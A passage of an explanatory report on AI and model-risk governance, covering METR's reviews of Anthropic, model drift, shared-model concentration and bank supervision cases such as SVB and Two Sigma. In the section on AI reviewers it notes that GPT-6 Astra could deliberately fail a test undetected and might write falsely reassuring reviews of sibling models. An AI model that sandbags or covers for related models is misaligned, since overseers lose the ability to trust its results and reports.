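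METR's expertise shows in the objections it raises. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That conclusion rested partly on a staff survey, which METR faulted for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had good reason to distrust such surveys. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

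METR's independence is more disputed. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations. Labs do, however, give it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

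Those ties would be a serious problem in an audit firm. But METR told the same company in May, October and November 2026 that its arguments or wording were not good enough, and a captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it did not simply find what it had set out to find. Friendship could still influence which questions METR asks, and nobody outside can measure that.

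Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. METR can't delay a release, and its reviews came too late to do so anyway. The August report covered the models of mid-July, but the reviews appeared in October and November, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Banks generally finish validating a model before they first use it.

Five days after METR's second review, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. METR's challenge may have brought the announcement forward, or METR and Anthropic may have reached the same view at about the same time.

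Access improved during the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the headline of a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This removes the most obvious flaw in October's terms and lets reviewers object while a decision is still open, but it doesn't oblige anyone to wait for them.

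### Whether outsiders can know enough

Labs can object that outsiders will always know too little to challenge them properly. The people who understand frontier training best mostly work for labs, and an evaluator who spends eleven weeks inside one will miss things that its staff learned over years. The most useful evidence is also the most valuable to competitors. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify. Brinsa reports that he defended them on the grounds that the information had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. That is a respectable safety reason, since publishing the information could add to the acceleration that the report was meant to warn about.

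The objection about expertise is weaker than it seems. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. A reviewer doesn't need to know how to train a model to notice that a survey is too small or that a public claim is stated more confidently than the private one it is based on. JPMorgan's reviewers could have asked for a comparison of two VaR figures without knowing how to trade credit derivatives.

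One reply to the objection about secrets is that bank examiners routinely read confidential loan files, trading positions and model documents, and the law restricts what they or the bank may disclose. Nobody argues that a bank should hide its positions from its supervisor because a rival could profit from them. Gyges quotes a passage from September in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this precedent when he proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab.

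METR's access is comparable to a bank examiner's, but METR can't require a lab to act. An examiner who finds a serious fault can keep it secret and still require the bank to act. METR's influence comes mostly from what it publishes, so a redaction may remove most of its leverage, while it would barely affect an examiner's. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which would give the redacted evidence to people with the power to use it.

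Labs could narrow the gap without new laws. For example, METR could give its complete findings to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic could commit to answering each finding in writing before its next major release. METR would publish the number and severity of the findings that remained open, without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic could still break the commitment, but the public would be able to see that it had.

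Secrecy matters less for a deployer than for a lab. A bank's validators can see everything about the payments agent except what the lab withholds about the model, and the bank can give them the power to refuse the agent access. For the lab's research agent, the natural challenger is an internal team whose deadlines don't depend on the agent, with an embedded outsider who can read the same records.

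### Whether AI can do the challenging

Good reviewers are scarce, so labs have begun to use AI as a reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its assessment of whether Claude models might be misaligned.

Using a model makes sense for checks that have a right answer someone can confirm afterwards. A current model would very probably detect that a spreadsheet divides by a sum where the documentation specifies an average, and it could check every formula overnight. It could also read all of the payments agent's traces to find any payment that exceeded the agent's limits.

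Judging whether research is convincing is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

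so the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. It may have been somewhat better than a coin, or scarcely better at all. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. The small sample makes that a weak sign of decline, but the rerun gives no sign that models improved at this judgement while they were improving rapidly at mathematics and programming.

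Choosing between proposals differs from validating a chatbot, and a model might do better with a clear standard to apply. But if people match the expert label only 77% of the time, a single human reviewer will also be wrong fairly often, so a company should want more than one for a Tier 1 decision.

Adding AI reviewers helps less if they share weaknesses. Let $q$ be the chance that one reviewer misses a flaw and $\rho$ the correlation between two reviewers' misses. The chance that both miss it is

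$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws independently, both miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and two copies of one model with the same instructions could come close to 20%. A model that can deliberately fail a test without detection, as GPT-6 Astra could, might also write a falsely reassuring review of a model from its own family.

The scan that missed Anthropic's fourth incident relied on what the company calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the searching. The wider search began with a simpler filter, which looked for signs of internet access such as public web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude. A simple filter that covers everything can usefully complement an agent that chooses where to look.

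An AI reviewer has no authority to make an owner act on its findings. If it produces forty findings about the payments agent and the owner can close them all with one click, they may have no more effect than the action plan that JPMorgan's reviewers wrote. A person outside the owner's department should have to accept or reject each serious finding, with a reason, before the agent gets its access. The bank can also test this process by planting known faults in old validation files, including a formula that divides by the wrong number, and counting how many the AI reports and how many of those the person acts on.

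## Changes to a model and failures shared across uses

Approval covers only the deployment that reviewers examined. Six months later, the bank may have switched to a different model, raised the payment limit and extended the deployment to more people, while the inventory still lists the old tier.

### Why a tier goes stale

Ordinary business decisions can change the scores behind a tier even when the model stays the same. A chatbot's autonomy score should rise when its team lets it issue refunds. A drafting assistant's consequence score should rise when someone in lending starts using it to write mortgage refusals. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a provider's new release or an updated collection of documents can also alter a deployment's behaviour without any change to the buyer's own code.

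The OCC's framework suggests that a bank assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur, according to Morrison Foerster. The owner will often decide what counts as "material", and would rather not reopen the review. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) find the same vagueness in the rules for AI labs and propose three kinds of trigger. A large shift in what a system can do, or in what it refuses, would lead to a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in behaviour would lead to updated documents. A change to a component, such as a safety filter or a tool, would lead to a logged disclosure.

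A deployer can likewise fix its triggers in advance. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | When it applies | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The model, its host, its instructions or its safety filters change | Behaviour on a fixed set of test cases |
| New tool or permission | The system can take a new action, reach new data or exceed an old limit | Consequence, irreversibility and autonomy scores; every limit |
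| New users | Anyone outside the groups in the inventory entry gets access | Exposure and data sensitivity scores; the range of test cases |
| Growth | Volume or value doubles | Exposure score; whether the fallback still works |
| New purpose | Staff use the system for something outside its stated purpose | All five scores |
| Incident | The system, or another that shares a component with it, fails seriously | The scores and controls that the failure calls into question |

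The list includes the host because the same model can behave differently depending on where a company buys it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not.

The company should measure growth from the last full review. If it measures from the last change, an owner can raise a $500 limit by 40% a month and reach about $3,800 after six months without ever doubling it in one step.

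### The payments pilot as it grows

Suppose the payments pilot goes well and the bank expands it during 2027.

| Month | Change | Evidence that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| February | From 30 to 300 payments a day; daily cap from $10,000 to $100,000 | The estimate of the worst day's loss, and the plan to pay by hand if the agent fails |
| April | A new model version, after the old one's fixed period ends on 31 March | All tests of how the agent reads invoices |
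| June | Staff at three subsidiaries can use it | Tests on invoices from the original 40 suppliers |
| September | Permission to change suppliers' bank details | The test of the approved-supplier list |

The agent was already in Tier 1 and stays there at all four steps, so a reviewer who checked only for a change of tier would find none. For a deployment already in the top tier, a trigger has to reopen the validation.

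September's change is the most dangerous, although it may look like a convenience. The payment system would still pay only those on the approved list, but a fraudster who persuaded the agent to replace a real supplier's account number could collect that supplier's payments. The pilot's inventory entry rules out this permission, and the bank should probably keep that restriction.

April's change invalidates less of the earlier evidence. The new version might misread invoices that the old one read correctly, but ordinary code in the payment system enforces the cap regardless of which model is used. The bank can keep its test results for that code and repeat only the tests of the model.

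A trigger can also lower a tier. If the bank stopped the agent from starting payments and left it to match invoices for a clerk, its irreversibility score should no longer be 5.

### Two Sigma's unapproved changes

All these triggers depend on someone finding out about the change. At Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to trade, an employee changed models without approval for almost two years.

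The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described Two Sigma's failures in a January 2025 order. Staff recognised weaknesses in the controls over the firm's models in or before March 2019, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. Among other weaknesses, many employees could edit a database that held some of the models' parameters, the settings that help determine a model's forecasts, so they could alter a model after the firm had approved it.

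In the meantime, one of its modellers made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The changes left some client funds and accounts more than $400 million better off in total than they would otherwise have been, and others about $165 million worse off. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

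According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a later complaint against the modeller, Jian Wu, alleges that the changes began in November 2021. The firm had therefore known about the weaknesses for about 32 months before the first alleged change. The complaint also alleges that Wu earned millions of dollars in extra pay from the scheme. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day as the complaint.

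The gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million, so anyone who monitored only the firm's total results would have had little reason to worry. But the clients who lost money were not the ones who gained, so each fund had to be monitored separately. Similarly, an update to a chatbot can cause harm that its average score doesn't show.

The payments agent's written instructions, list of tools and limits are its equivalent of a parameter file. A bank can store a digital fingerprint of the approved versions (a short code that changes if anyone edits the files) and have the payment system block an agent whose fingerprint doesn't match. The people who can edit the files should not be able to approve a new fingerprint.

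The SEC also alleges that Wu's changes made at least fourteen models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he told the firm that their forecasts were unique. If that is right, Two Sigma was counting some forecasts about a share twice while believing they were separate. It would have made larger bets than it intended, and an error in one of the copied models would have spread to the copies.

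### Buying a model that the seller can change

A fingerprint works only for files the bank holds. The frontier model is on the lab's or a cloud provider's computers, and the bank cannot inspect it.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies still expect a bank that buys a vendor's model to validate it, using its own staff or outsiders. They consider it sound practice to understand the model's concept, design, development data and performance, then to monitor it and compare its results with real outcomes. A bank that customises the model should also document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. The guidance excludes generative AI, but these practices are reasonable for any supplier's model.

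A deployer of a frontier model can do roughly half of this. It can measure performance, track outcomes and document its customisation, which consists of its own instructions and tools, but it usually cannot learn much about the model's design or training data.

Providers also promise little about how long a model will last. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined the documentation and contracts of five AI providers and one hosting company. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay stable. The stated notice period for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and providers can edit the documents that set it at any time. In the two cases Facchini could check, the providers gave three months' notice instead of the six months in their policies. One was OpenAI, which announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a dated version of GPT-4.1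 on 14 January 2027.

A bank with a three-month validation queue, as in the earlier example, would start on the replacement on the day the old model disappears.

A model's name also may not identify the version in use, because some names are aliases that a provider can redirect to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers they scored published a list of which dated version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Six had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so a deployer's contract should give it the right to test the model.

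### How much models change under one name

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next word or fragment of a word. These probabilities fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year.

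Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a buyer might expect to be the most stable. OpenAI's 19 services had no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though by the $3/p$ rule for clean tests that is consistent with a rate of up to 0.43 changes a year. The method doesn't show whether a shift came from new hardware or a new model, or whether customers would notice it. It is useful as an alarm because it costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities.

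Facchini measured changes that would matter to a customer. The study had models from several providers act as investors and decide how much to put into a start-up. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. The study made 248,400 calls in all, in runs of 5,400, during September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

Founders from elite universities got more money in every run. To compare runs, Facchini divided the difference between the two groups' average amounts by the typical spread of the amounts. For the dated version of GPT-4.1, the elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, although the model's name and the prompts stayed the same, and it was 0.38 five weeks later. An advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared over the same year.

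The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is good ($p = 0.005$), but it is weaker for any single effect because none passed the strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names. Over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that did pass that test and that a yearly fairness audit could have missed.

A bias can persist in a replacement model but take a different form. Among the founders that the older DeepSeek model funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more on average than the others. That gap fell to €9,000 in its successor, but the gap between the two groups' chances of getting any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who rechecked only the average amounts would have reported an improvement.

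Dangerous changes may also look trivial. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude models in which one newer version wrapped its output in extra data and another returned errors on structured tasks. A person could ignore the extra data, but a payment system built to read a plain invoice number might reject the output or take the wrong number from it.

### Testing a new version

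A deployer needs a fixed set of cases to run on every version. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure, the share of cases in which the outcome changes:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here $g(x)$ is what the system does with case $x$, for example pay, query or reject. If the new version treats 60 of 1,000 stored invoices differently, $D$ is 6%.

Some of those 60 changes may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The bank should therefore also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 40 invoices, the update may have caused few of the 60 changes.

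Somebody should still read all 60 changed decisions, because the new version may have corrected 35 and introduced mistakes in the other 25, even though its accuracy would rise by one percentage point. The measure also doesn't detect changes in the details when the outcome is the same, such as paying the right supplier the wrong amount, so the bank has to compare amounts and account numbers separately.

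Comparing only an agent's decisions across repeated runs can miss differences in the actions it took. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents several times on invented compliance alerts and data problems. On 50 compliance alerts, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs 82% of the time, but used its tools in the same order only 44% of the time. In one data problem, it chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one.

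The number of repetitions also affects the result. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that $k$ runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so a vendor that reports consistency should also report $k$.

A model that misreads an invoice the same way every time is easy to audit but still wrong. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, found that two small models produced identical text in all 16 runs at the least random setting, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. They rank the small models as fit for all regulated tasks. Identical text does not show that the answers are correct, so a bank should test accuracy first and treat consistency as a separate requirement where it has to reproduce a decision later.

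### Two hundred small uses

So far each deployment has had its own tier and tests. But one bad update to a model can affect every deployment that runs on it.

Suppose a bank has 200 Tier 3 uses. Each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, at a cost of 1. The unit could be $10,000 or a day's work for a department. The expected yearly loss is

$$200 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 2$$

This is true whether the uses fail independently or all together, because the average does not depend on how failures are grouped. However, the range of possible yearly outcomes differs greatly between the two cases.

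| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 13% | 99% |
| Chance of losing 8 or more | about 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 200 | practically zero | 1% |

The bank with the shared cause could easily go ten years without a failure, while the other bank would have one or two in most years. A manager who judged by these records would probably conclude, wrongly, that the bank with the shared cause was safer.

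Most real cases are somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two uses' failures, the variance of the total loss is

$$n p (1-p)\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With $n = 200$ and $p = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 1.4 when $\rho$ is 0 and 19.9 when it is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 6.4. The risk can therefore be several times larger than the uses' individual scores imply, even when the uses aren't identical.

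A shared failure occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 after a US government export-control directive (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). According to Facchini, they were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Every deployment that depended on them lost its model at once, however well its owner had validated it.

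When Fable 5 returned from suspension, it also had new usage limits and a new safety filter that might block harmless requests, Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The underlying model was the same, but a deployer's old tests did not cover the new filter. A model that returns from suspension should therefore count as a new version.

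### A tier for the shared model

The owner of each small use in the example was right to choose Tier 3, and a reviewer who checked all 200 scores would find no errors. Someone would have to add up the uses to see the risk.

The bank can do this with the list of shared components it keeps beside its inventory. As a rough rule, it could give a component 1 point for each Tier 3 use that depends on it, 10 for each Tier 2 use and 100 for each Tier 1 use, and put any component with 100 points or more in Tier 1. The model behind the 200 small uses has 200 points, so it belongs in Tier 1, although each use keeps its own tier.

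The duties then attach to the model. It gets a named owner, a full set of tests before any use moves to a new version, and a plan for its sudden loss. A Tier 1 review of the model would take twelve person-weeks by the earlier estimate, whereas moving all 200 uses to Tier 2 would take another 400. Attaching the duties to the model also keeps re-tiering manageable. If each new version required even one day's work on every entry, a bank with 800 entries would need 160 person-weeks per release.

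An AI lab has the same problem with its internal agents. If the research agent and the system that monitors it run on the same model, the monitor could fail when the lab needs it. The lab should give the shared model a tier based on everything that depends on it, including the lab's safety tools.

### Limits on concentration

A bank can also limit how much depends on one model. Suppose it moves 100 of the 200 uses to a second model that fails independently of the first. The expected loss is still 2. The chance of losing all 200 falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least 100 roughly doubles, to about 2%. This is a good change if the bank can survive losing 100 but not 200.

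A second supplier protects against one supplier's outage or withdrawal, but may not protect against weaknesses that their models share. In Facchini's study, the preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers. A bank that split its hiring tools between two of those providers would probably find a similar bias in both.

The bank also has to test, monitor and pay for a second model, and staff will know each one less well. Requiring a second model for every drafting tool would be wasteful. A sensible limit would cap how many processes depend on the same model, counting only those the bank cannot stop for three weeks, such as paying suppliers.

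### Fallbacks that people have tried

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system, keep working and recover. This is sensible for each use, but none of the 200 small uses would qualify for this planning, whereas the model they share would qualify once it had its own tier.

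A fallback can also stop working as volume grows, even if nobody changes it. The payments agent's fallback is for staff to enter payments by hand. If each payment takes four minutes, 30 a day take two hours. The six staff in the inventory entry have about 45 working hours a day between them, so they could enter at most 675 payments, and only if they did nothing else. If the agent's volume grew to 1,000 payments a day, the staff could not enter them all.

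Testing departments separately can also hide a shortage of backup staff. Suppose twenty departments each show that they can manage without AI by borrowing two people from the same temporary team of ten. Every drill would succeed, but an outage that hit all twenty would require 40 people. The bank should switch off the shared model for everyone for one morning of its choosing and see which departments cannot cope.

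### Dependence on a few suppliers

The same arithmetic applies across a financial system when many banks rely on the same model or provider. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could create systemic risk if one of them were disrupted, especially if firms could not switch quickly to another. It also warned that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit.

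In an October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, treated third-party dependence and supplier concentration as a main vulnerability. It also found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption. Regulators may therefore not yet know how many banks would lose an important service if one model disappeared.

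In 2026 the OCC's framework addressed the issue at the level of individual banks. Morrison Foerster lists concentrations, incidents and exceptions to controls among the items a bank may include in its internal AI reports. A bank can report only its own concentrations because it can't see those at other banks.

This matters when banks choose a fallback. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of the banks' AI work and another 20%, and every customer of the first has named the second as its backup. If the first fails, the second will face four times its usual load. Each bank may have tested the switch successfully, but when no other bank was switching. For its most important processes, a bank needs at least one fallback that requires no frontier model, such as staff who still know how to do the work.

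## What outside supervisors catch and miss

A supervisor can find out how many banks have chosen the same backup supplier by asking them all. No bank can see this on its own. A supervisor can also compel a bank to fix a fault, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. In one long official review, European supervisors found thousands of faults in banks' models and made the banks correct them. In another, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had noticed a bank's main weaknesses but acted too late.

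### What an examiner can do

Examiners work for a supervisor, such as the OCC or the Federal Reserve, and inspect banks from the inside. They can read a bank's confidential records, including its board minutes. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026), which the American agencies issued in July 2026, addresses the most sensitive material.

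An examiner who finds a weakness can respond in several ways. The usual American ones, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Response | Effect | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory or spoken comment | The bank decides whether to act | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The bank has to fix a named weakness, and examiners check the repair | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may face closer supervision and limits on expansion | No |
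| Memorandum of understanding | The bank's directors agree in writing to a list of repairs | No |
| Formal order or fine | The order binds the bank legally and can cap its growth | Yes |

The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent kind of MRA, which requires immediate attention.

Suppose an examiner discovers that the payments agent's $500 limit exists only in its written instructions. The examiner could mention this to the agent's owner or issue an MRA with a deadline. If the bank missed the deadline, the supervisor could move towards an order.

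Most of these steps are confidential, so the public hears about supervision mainly when it has failed. Outsiders cannot count the faults that banks repaired after an MRA. The European review is valuable partly because it counted routine faults too.

### The European Central Bank's review of models

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Many of them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The main measure is a ratio:

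$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

Risk-weighted assets, the denominator of a bank's capital ratio, count a risky loan for more than a safe one. If a model underestimates risk, the denominator is too small and the bank looks stronger than it is.

In 2016 the ECB began to check whether banks' internal models followed the rules and gave comparable results. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. For credit risk, the reviewers chose only the most material and critical models. Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks' own validators had the most reason to examine them closely.

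The investigators still reported more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. The ECB grades each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), and about 30% were F3 or F4.

| What the investigators examined | Investigations with at least one F3 or F4 finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Loss given default, loans to households and small firms | 95% |
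| Both estimates, loans to larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Value-at-risk methods for trading | about 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for trading partners' defaults | 60% |

Loss given default is the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower stops paying. It is hard to estimate because recovering the money can take many years. In about a third of household and small-firm cases, banks could not link a restructured loan to the original. In 71% of these cases, they did not count the loss from easing the borrower's terms.

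A separate check of 55 banks covered the organisation around their credit models. All 55 received letters, which together covered 639 practices that departed from the ECB's reading of the rules, including 89 on changes to models and 88 on validation. Few banks had a comprehensive framework for model risk, and some had not made their validators independent enough. Most lacked a proper written procedure for re-rating borrowers after a material change to a model.

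The ECB followed up with 253 legally binding decisions, some of which it was still issuing when it published the report. About three-quarters contained a "limitation", which restricts a model's use or changes its results until the bank has fixed the fault, so the bank can't benefit from an understated risk figure in the meantime. JPMorgan's reviewers had no such safeguard in 2012, when they approved a VaR model in return for a promise to automate its spreadsheets.

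The ECB estimated that the limitations and the model changes it approved would together raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. If banks had to hold capital equal to 10% of that increase, they would need about €27.5 billion more.

Some of the 12% probably reflects banks understating their risk, since the study of German loans by Behn, Haselmann and Vig found under-reporting of the same kind. But the figure may overstate the problem, because the ECB acted at once where a fault made capital too low and had less reason to hurry where one made it too high. The ECB also said that some findings reflected different national readings of the rules or unclear earlier guidance. Overall, it concluded that banks could keep using their models.

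The review took about five years, and banks had another 12 to 18 months to comply with more than 40% of the resulting obligations. That pace suits a mortgage model that a bank may keep for a decade, but a frontier model could be retired before investigators finish their report on it.

The ECB tended to tell banks to change their practices where the rules prescribed a method, but more often told them to document and justify their approach better where the rules let them design their own. AI labs write their own safety policies, so an inspector who enforces those policies may likewise find it easier to get better explanations than to change a lab's behaviour.

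### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as customers deposited money faster than the bank could lend it. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together the two sums were about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. In April the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of what had gone wrong, including in its own supervision.

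One of the bank's measures of interest-rate risk was the economic value of equity, which is roughly what its assets are worth minus what its deposits cost it over their lifetime. For a small rise in rates of $\Delta r$, the change is about

$$\Delta E \approx -(D_A A - D_L L)\,\Delta r$$

Here $A$ is the value of the assets and $L$ is the value of the deposits. $D_A$ and $D_L$ are their durations, the average number of years the money is tied up. The bank can look up a bond's duration but has to estimate a deposit's, because most customers can withdraw their money whenever they like.

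Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets, a duration of four years, and $90 billion of deposits. Its equity is $10 billion. If rates rise by two percentage points, the loss depends heavily on the guess about deposits:

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss of economic value | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years (customers leave at once) | $8.0 billion | 80% |
| 2 years | $4.4 billion | 44% |
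| 4 years | $0.8 billion | 8% |

If this bank had a 20% limit, it could end a breach by changing its assumption from two years to four, without changing how risky its bonds are.

Silicon Valley Bank did something similar. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, it had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its modelling assumptions about deposit duration. The Federal Reserve called the new assumptions "counterintuitive", since customers have more reason to move their money when rates rise. Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

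It treated its liquidity tests in much the same way. These tests estimate whether a bank could pay customers who withdraw their money. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests, and managers switched to less conservative assumptions. They also tried to arrange more funding but had not finished before the run.

### Why supervisors acted too late

The supervisors had seen much of this. By the end of 2021, the Federal Reserve had noted in an internal report that the bank was in breach of its limit on economic value, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

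| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Rated management satisfactory, while repeatedly noting weak risk management |
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | Identified weaknesses in interest-rate risk, but sent only advisories or spoken comments |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on governance and risk management |
| August 2022 | Made their first downgrade since 2017 |
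| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding that the interest-rate simulations were "not reliable" |
| March 2023 | Had a further downgrade and a memorandum of understanding still in preparation |

Staff had spent more than seven months on the memorandum. The bank failed with 31 findings open, about three times as many as similar banks had.

One cause of the delay was the Federal Reserve's own tiering. It sorted most banks by size, and Silicon Valley Bank moved into the group above $100 billion in February 2021. Its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20, but the new team postponed its first ratings by six months because it needed time to learn about the bank. In November 2021, staff also questioned whether they could reasonably lower a rating they had confirmed in July. The bank's own controls lagged its growth even more than its supervision did. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision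 of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes them as unsuitable even for a $50 billion firm.

The measures for smaller banks also misled the supervisors. By one common measure, "core" deposits divided by total assets, the bank's funding looked stable. But its core deposits were mostly in large, uninsured accounts, whose owners had the most to lose by leaving their money there. Michael Hsu's warning about outdated categories applies here.

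The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also describes a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and sought consensus before acting. It adds that policy in those years had raised the burden of proof on supervisors, which in some cases made them slower and more reluctant to escalate.

This last conclusion is the most disputed, because the Federal Reserve was judging decisions that its earlier leaders had made. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) two months after the failure that examiners had relied on MRAs without ranking them or aiming them at the risks that brought the bank down. The Federal Reserve's own list gives this some support, since it includes an MRA on how finely the bank graded its loans and another on the design of its liquidity tests, as if they mattered equally.

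According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), examiners should have looked closely at interest-rate risk, the main issue. Both explanations can be true, since examiners wrote many findings but were slow to press the few that mattered most.

### The American change of course

In 2025 and 2026 American supervisors adopted the view that they had been criticising banks too often for the wrong things.

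SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies, states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote also refers to rules from 2021 that already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the 2011 guidance on models contained no such assurance, and many banks had treated it as compulsory.

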